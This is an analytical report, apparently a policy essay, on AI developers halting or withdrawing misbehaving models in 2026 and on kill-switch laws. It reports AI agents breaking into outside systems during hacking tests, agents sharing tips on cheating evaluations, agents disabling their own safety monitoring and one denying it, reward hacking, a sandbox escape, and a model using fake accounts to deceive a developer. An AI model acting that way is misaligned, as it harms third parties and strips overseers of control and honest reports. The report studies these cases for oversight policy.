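| Pause unless staff rule out a problem in time | 10 | 0 | 20 |

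The new rule stops six more real problems but adds 20 needless pauses. It is worth having if leaving a real problem running does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a needless pause (20 ÷ 6). That seems likely for a break-in at another company, as long as a pause loses only a few hours of computing.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That should have been early enough to stop them, since once inside they needed nearly another 13 hours to get from a single server process to high-level control across several groups of machines. But OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may be worse at catching a new kind of misbehaviour.

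The rule is less certain to have changed the decision on 27 June, because it works better when responders are unsure than when they are confident but wrong. The responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, which should now lead to a pause. But if they thought it was normal for a hacking test, they might have classed the alert as a false positive and carried on.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff on call do not respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. This would reduce the need for someone willing to act in a crisis. People would still have to decide in advance which alerts count as severe, and someone would have to approve each restart. OpenAI says its revised response plan will make clear who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

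Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely. If those models used $50 million worth of computing, monitoring them would cost about another $10 million. A company pays this whether or not anything goes wrong, so it is always tempted to monitor less, as OpenAI had done with the tests that led to the break-in. Less monitoring can mean that staff never get the alert they need to apply the 30-minute rule.

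### How far the pause shows willingness

In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that the pause OpenAI announced in August was the first time it had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the pause came at great cost and delayed its research. Because the pause affected OpenAI's newest models, it is better evidence of willingness to switch off an AI than locking away a research model that few people used.

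But OpenAI had more than one reason to act. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to have safeguards during development for models that capable. Even a perfectly obedient model could reach that level, and a criminal could misuse it. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

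Judging by the dates, the break-in still seems to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably begun by 4 August. The company made its formal finding about Astra on the night of 6 August. Early test results may have worried staff before then, but the pause seems to have started before the finding that could have required it. Astra's hacking ability is a better explanation for the stricter controls that followed.

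OpenAI also faced more outside scrutiny in August than in June. By the time OpenAI paused training, Hugging Face had announced the attack and OpenAI had admitted its part in it. State attorneys general soon asked the company to preserve documents. In June, when no outsiders were watching, staff let the test continue. They had weaker evidence then, so the contrast does not prove that publicity led to the pause. But the August pause does not show what OpenAI would do about a serious problem that only its own staff knew about.

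OpenAI also never presented the pause as open-ended. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported early in August that the company would eventually release Astra. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, 38 days after it disclosed the break-in, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. A short pause can be adequate if the company fixes the problem, and it is much easier to order than an indefinite halt.

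OpenAI presented its evidence for moving ahead in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and judged that its safeguards made the risk of severe harm low enough for release. In a staged version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol had gone after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

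These results suggest a real improvement, and OpenAI designed one of the tests around the failure it had just seen. But a result of zero is less reassuring if Astra recognised the tests. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers at first and added monitoring that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these protections might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The company was therefore willing to make its new product somewhat less convenient for customers.

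OpenAI decided when the evidence was good enough to restart. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety, but no outside body had to approve the restart. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's planned fixes. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questions whether a self-imposed slowdown can hold under commercial pressure. OpenAI's slowdown held for several weeks, but outsiders cannot independently check whether the company restarted because the risk had fallen enough or because further delay had become too expensive.

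### Later disclosures

In early September, researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes more than 15,000 edits dating back to mid-May. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used the site as another message board to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks. The company replied that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry needed a standard for reporting such incidents.

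OpenAI then began publishing incidents under its own framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the first six, released on 16 September, all came from training or evaluation. They included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission. OpenAI published four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

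A company can publish an incident without halting the model involved, and a halt achieves less when the problem is discovered late. If staff find it months afterwards, the run that caused it has probably ended, and the company may have used the same model to build others. It can still retrain, restrict or withdraw those models, but each of these steps is more disruptive than ending one test would have been, which makes the decision harder even for people who would readily have stopped the original run.

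Later in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of them then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Such behaviour directly threatens the 30-minute rule, because the 30 minutes start only when a monitor raises an alert.

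## Withdrawals and non-withdrawals at other developers

OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol after the model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic also discovered in 2026 that its models had broken into outside companies' systems, but it did not announce that it would withdraw the ones its customers were using. Yet in June, it had responded to a US government order by withdrawing its two most capable public and partner models from everyone within hours.

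The table sets these decisions beside some older ones.

| Case | What people found | What stopped | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Racist and abusive posts | The whole chatbot | Microsoft | Permanently |
| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Hostile and emotional replies | Long conversations | Microsoft | Microsoft began easing the limits after four days |
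| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery | The update | OpenAI | Permanently |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | No new fault; GPT-5 replaced it | Access in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Days for paying users, who lost it again in February 2026 |
| Training of Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Reward hacking | Three days of training, which Anthropic undid | Anthropic | Training resumed from an earlier point |
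| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exceptional hacking ability | General release | Anthropic | Two months, until a successor with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | All customers' access | US government | About two weeks for some users of Mythos 5, 19 days for Fable 5 |
| Break-ins by Claude models, July 2026 | Unauthorised access to outside systems | Hacking tests and some training | Anthropic | Up to several weeks, and longer for some training tasks |

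### Anthropic's halts before the summer

In February 2026, Anthropic staff saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and it added excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company returned to a version of the model from before it learned these habits and changed the training tasks that had taught them.

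This was a prompt halt for misalignment, and it lost only three days of training on a model that had no customers. A more disruptive halt followed in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its practice tasks for about a month. It had been producing tasks faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs were accidentally training on models' written reasoning. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer.

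Also in April, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026), Anthropic feared what criminals or hostile states might do with a model that could find unknown flaws in real software and write working attacks on them. The article's headline instead links the decision to misbehaviour in a test, when the model broke out of its sandbox, emailed a researcher to announce this, and posted on public channels without being asked.

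Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including 12 named launch partners, for defensive security work. This remedy fits that second reason better, because choosing trustworthy users reduces misuse but does much less about a model that leaves its sandbox on its own initiative.

Amodei later listed the delay among the steps that had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the steps were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue because of a dangerous ability, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a model it distrusted.

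### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was available only to a small group of trusted partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The deadline was 90 minutes, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

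The government was worried about misuse, not scheming. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it on the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that holding every company to this standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, which supported part of this argument. It also reports that testers in the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, judged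 both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong.

Others objected to how the government had acted. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that researchers signed open letters calling for the models' return and that members of Congress from both parties demanded the legal justification. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on AI from earlier that month did not provide a legal basis either.

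On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

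The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model from a very large number of users in an evening if it runs the model on servers it controls. A company that leaves such a model running for weeks therefore cannot easily claim that withdrawal is technically impossible.

Several things made this withdrawal easier than most would be. Customers had had Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to older Claude models. Anthropic could truthfully tell them it had no choice. The order also stopped only access, which is enough to prevent misuse by outsiders but not to contain a scheming model. The weights stayed where they were, and the order as Anthropic described it did not bar the company's American staff from using them.

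The episode also shows that a government can halt a model without the developer's agreement. Officials acted on evidence that Anthropic considered far too weak, and customers lost access to the models for 19 days over what may have been a false alarm. A government with the same power and the same low threshold might act early on signs of scheming, but it would first have to learn of them. In June, officials learned of the problem from a report by another company's researchers, whereas signs of scheming are more likely to be in the developer's own records.

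### Break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests, and it stopped all such tests that day after seeing that some models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest of which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates to April. A fourth, found in August, went back to January. Anthropic halted the tests within hours of noticing the problem, but it had gone unnoticed for months. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed either.

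In all four incidents, Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site that programmers use. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped when it realised where it was.

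On 30 July, Anthropic judged these cases to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the company also told Congress that the set-up was to blame and later backed away from that claim. By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

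Experiments had prompted the change. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record after editing what it could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs.

This was misalignment but probably not scheming. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. This was deception, but of an outsider rather than one of its overseers.

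Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it added monitoring and stronger sandboxes, and paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. It had resumed most of this work by 31 August. It did not announce that it was withdrawing Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. In a defence similar to OpenAI's of Sol, Anthropic said that the models had run without the safeguards that protect ordinary customers, and that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents.

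That defence is reasonable for Opus 4.7 but not for Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst, because Anthropic's partners use it without the hacking safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still drawing up rules for those partners. They are carefully chosen, and defenders may lose a lot without the model. But these are reasons to accept the risk, whereas the argument from safeguards is that the risk is small.

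In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic credits changes in training with at least some of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test. If recognition explains the improvement, replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would reduce the danger by less than these figures suggest.

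### Anthropic's case against a pause

On 14 August, between its two explanations of the break-ins, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models. It raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic held that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later.

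The two companies differed less in practice than this suggests. Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that it had also paused some training, and Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. OpenAI's pause was broader, since Anthropic paused only the riskier training tasks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly argues that the known misalignment in its models will do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of what remains. It does not argue that the models are fully aligned. On this reasoning, catching a model misbehaving is grounds for a halt only if it raises the company's own estimate of the risk of catastrophe far enough.

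In October, METR published an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

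The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Their opinion supports Anthropic's decision not to pause in August but undermines the company's main reasons for it. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the case for continuing weakens with each more capable model. If the methods would miss a higher risk, Anthropic could be entirely willing to halt but never see the result that would make it do so.

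METR had much better access for another review, which covered the risk that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Meta and Google

Models from Meta and Google also entered outside systems during tests. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked a third party after an independent testing company mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July and revised it in September, so Meta's explanation may also change.

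Meta's model was still in development, so there was no customer access to withdraw. Neither company is known to have withdrawn a public model over these incidents. Either could have stopped a test or a training run without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is poor evidence about what their staff did.

### Tay, Bing and GPT-4o

Developers have been quicker to act when a chatbot embarrassed them in public. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned partly from the people who talked to it. Users soon had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

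In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft kept it running but limited people to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Many users wanted the longer conversations back. Four days after setting the limits, Microsoft raised them to six and 60, and it went on raising them.

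In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. It started to reverse the update about three days after the release, amid widespread mockery and concern. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

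OpenAI found it much harder to remove GPT-4o altogether. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it dropped the older model from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested that they had lost a companion or a collaborator they relied on, and within about a day OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice and despite further protests. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that is still many people because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. By then, families had also sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide.

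Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. People defended the model partly because of the warmth that worried OpenAI's critics. In the robot experiments, volunteers heard a plea from the machine itself, but here the pleas came from customers, who could also cancel their subscriptions. GPT-4o had been in use for 15 months by August 2025, compared with a few days for the flattering update and for Fable 5. If a developer discovered scheming late in a popular model's life, many users might not believe the accusation.

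### Whether misalignment leads to slower withdrawals

Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day because of the embarrassment it caused, and Fable 5 was withdrawn within hours because of a legal order. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced the withdrawal of any model that customers were using in response to the break-ins of 2026. This might suggest that developers take misalignment less seriously than bad publicity or the law.

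The GPT-4o update is a counterexample. OpenAI had not intended the model to flatter people, so this was misalignment in the broad sense, and the company reversed the update within days. Anthropic also stopped its hacking tests on the day it saw signs of trouble. Both halts caused little disruption, because OpenAI could return to the previous version of GPT-4o and no customer used Anthropic's tests.

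Companies are probably also more likely to withdraw a model when the public can see the problem. Anyone on Twitter could read Tay's posts, and anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery, so the companies could not dispute the facts or wait for more evidence. The evidence of the break-ins was in internal records that Anthropic did not search for months, and weeks later people still disagreed about what it meant. Scheming would be even harder to see than the break-ins were.

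The cases are too few to separate these explanations. Three models available to customers, Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were involved in the 2026 break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Even if a developer had a 50% chance of withdrawing a model in such circumstances, there would be a one in eight chance (0.5³) that all three stayed in use. If Anthropic in effect made a single decision about its two models, that chance rises to one in four. None of the three was a clear case of scheming, so there is no recorded example of a developer deciding whether to withdraw a public model it had caught scheming.

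## How often harmful AI is stopped, and who has the legal power to stop it

The decisions of 2026 involved a handful of developers. For a wider view, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. His copy, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. In about 80% of the incidents he analysed, nothing stopped the system.

### What counted as a stop

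Perez developed his questions using 80 incidents and finalized them before having two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them separately for the other 1,400. He set the rules for settling disagreements after looking at a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the full set. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

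Perez counts an action as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots off duty within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. His 972 incidents without a stop therefore include both accidents that lasted seconds and systems that people left running for years.

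Companies and other private organisations stopped the system in 76 of the remaining 241 incidents. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Government agencies stopped the system in 58 incidents, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A cutoff built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

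### Why most systems kept running

The models also classified each incident by whether a stop would have been feasible, and they classified none as impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop (35%), someone already had a switch or a legal power that would have stopped the system and did not use it. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal authority to permit or compel the use of an existing means, or nobody had built the necessary technology.

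| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Perez illustrates the lack of authority to stop harmful AI with COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor any other body stopped its use.

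Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 incidents involving agents. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so this finding is weak evidence about systems like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

People used an available stop in about 240 incidents and left one unused in about 340, so they stopped the system in roughly 41% of the incidents where they could. The unused stops are the closest evidence on willingness, although the category does not separate people who refused to act from people who never noticed the problem.

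Some of the 506 incidents with missing legal authority may also involve unwillingness. If a company could switch off its own system but had no duty to, one coder might label the stop available and another might label the authority to compel it missing. Claude and Codex disagreed about which of these labels applied in 273 incidents. If all 506 were counted as cases in which someone had the means and did not use them, such cases would rise from 35% to 87% of the incidents without a stop. That is surely too high, because many of the 506 concern deepfakes and similar content that had spread across platforms.

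### How far to trust the numbers

The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably omits systems that someone quietly stopped before they did harm. For instance, Anthropic undid three days of training in February, and this stayed private for months. The 80% figure therefore describes only known harms, and the rate for all dangerous AI behaviour could be quite different.

The coding is also uncertain. The two models' codes for what stopped the system matched in 80% of the retained incidents, but their codes for whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. Perez then settled the differences. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the codes had matched, chosen mainly from the harder cases, and changed the coding of 5.

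The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because he thought the main gap was the lack of a duty to remove such content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those cases as technical gaps instead would lower the legal share from 80% to about 41%. The rule does not affect the conclusion that most harmful systems kept running.

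The record contains very little about scheming. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political fixation in its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case shows that the system was hiding its aims.

More autonomous systems were stopped more often, in 32% of incidents with agents compared with 18% with non-agentic tools. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of AI that acts on its own or because the danger was greater. The models' judgements about autonomy were also among their least reliable.

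### Laws that require or allow a halt

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding provision that lets public authorities order a halt, requires private parties to carry one out, or requires AI systems to be built so that they can be halted.

| Law | Who can or must act | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Organisations using high-risk systems must suspend their own use; public authorities can order systems or models off the market | Risk, or a breach of the Act |
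| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown, which the recipient must carry out unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | Breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers must fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
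| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers must stop generating illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators can order it to stop | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The developer must revoke a customer's licence | The customer disables the system's labelling of its output |

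None of the 40 specifies who may approve a restart or what evidence approval requires. OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests in July showed that this gap is serious.

The best-known provision is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and requires that a human overseer be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar ...". The system must then halt "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. Perez points out that the developer has to provide the button but no public authority can order anyone to press it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

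A separate provision lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the EU's most relevant power over a scheming model, but it applies to models on the market. It may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

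California nearly adopted a broader rule, but the governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the model, its training, and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would use this ability, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

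Two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That comes close to a legal definition of scheming, but neither law gives the state the power to halt a model reported for it.

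The federal government has no dedicated power to stop a harmful AI either. Under the executive order of June 2026, officials are to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing, and it does not name anyone who could halt a running model. When the government acted against Anthropic's models later that month, it used export controls.

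### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would create such a power. According to its sponsor's draft, it covers a company that offers others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The company would have to keep the ability to cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

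- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or obtaining its own weights.

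*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a power over models that endanger human life or the economy, but the draft bill is broader. It would also apply to concealment from a monitor, even if nobody is harmed, so it would cover much of what people mean by scheming. Read literally, the draft's last item would also cover an AI that pads a student's paper with irrelevant references.

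The secretary of homeland security would issue any order through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The homeland security secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, and the response must be proportionate to it. Perez notes that officials therefore cannot use the power before an incident, even if they can see one coming.

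A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. The higher fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, which a company earning more than that from a model could pay out of the model's revenue. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which might worry a large developer more.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in

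Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Lieu's office claimed in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the break-in and the government's action against Anthropic. But the draft dates from 13 July, before the public knew about the break-in, and the bill is poorly suited to that case.

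The first difficulty is the revenue test. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, so it earned nothing from Sol in 2025. If "such technology" means a particular model, the bill would not cover any model in its first calendar year on sale. If it means a company's large models in general, OpenAI would probably qualify. The secretary could settle this by rule, because the draft lets the department update the bill's definitions.

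Even then, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI never offered the research model that did most of the damage, so the bill could apply to the incident only because of Sol, which accounted for a small share of the activity.

The larger obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.) OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu himself writes in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that it began in a sandboxed test.

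Officials could reply that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. On this reading, the agents pursued an unintended goal outside the test when they entered another company's systems. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still trying to improve their test scores, and that the draft does not define "other structured testing". The outcome is uncertain, but a government that had to defend an order in court would have a weak case.

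An order would also have come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI had already stopped the tests by the time it traced the break-in to its agents, and it would have had until 4 August to report the incident. An order after that could still have affected whether Sol stayed on sale.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to find it, and they might test less if every result could lead to a government order. Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would keep most of this benefit. It would also remove the main obstacle to covering the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, all of which began in tests.

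In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, which may help him if he has to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress. In September, John Kennedy planned a similar bill in the Senate. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to move. One of them, Mark Warner, said even after a break-in by runaway agents that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

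### Whether outsiders should be able to order a halt

The best argument for an outside power is that officials lose no revenue when a model stops and can bind a developer's rivals too.

The most obvious objection is that the government could abuse the bill. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that it would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The worry is reasonable, because the definition of an unintended goal is broad enough that officials could use it as an excuse to act against a company they dislike, and the June order had already shown that they might act without publishing their legal basis.

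As protection, the bill would require the secretary to report each order to Congress, and would let the company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the order would have no expiry date and would stay in force during these challenges, and the request for reconsideration would fail if the secretary did not answer it within five days. Perez proposes that emergency orders should state their reasons, lapse unless officials show again that they are necessary, and set conditions for restarting. Those changes would make wrongful orders easier to end without delaying justified ones. However, the draft would not prevent the government from avoiding these safeguards by using export controls again.

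A halt could also harm people who depend on the system. The draft requires officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, but does not expressly require this when they issue an order. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. This would make officials more willing to order a halt and would reduce the damage from a mistaken one.

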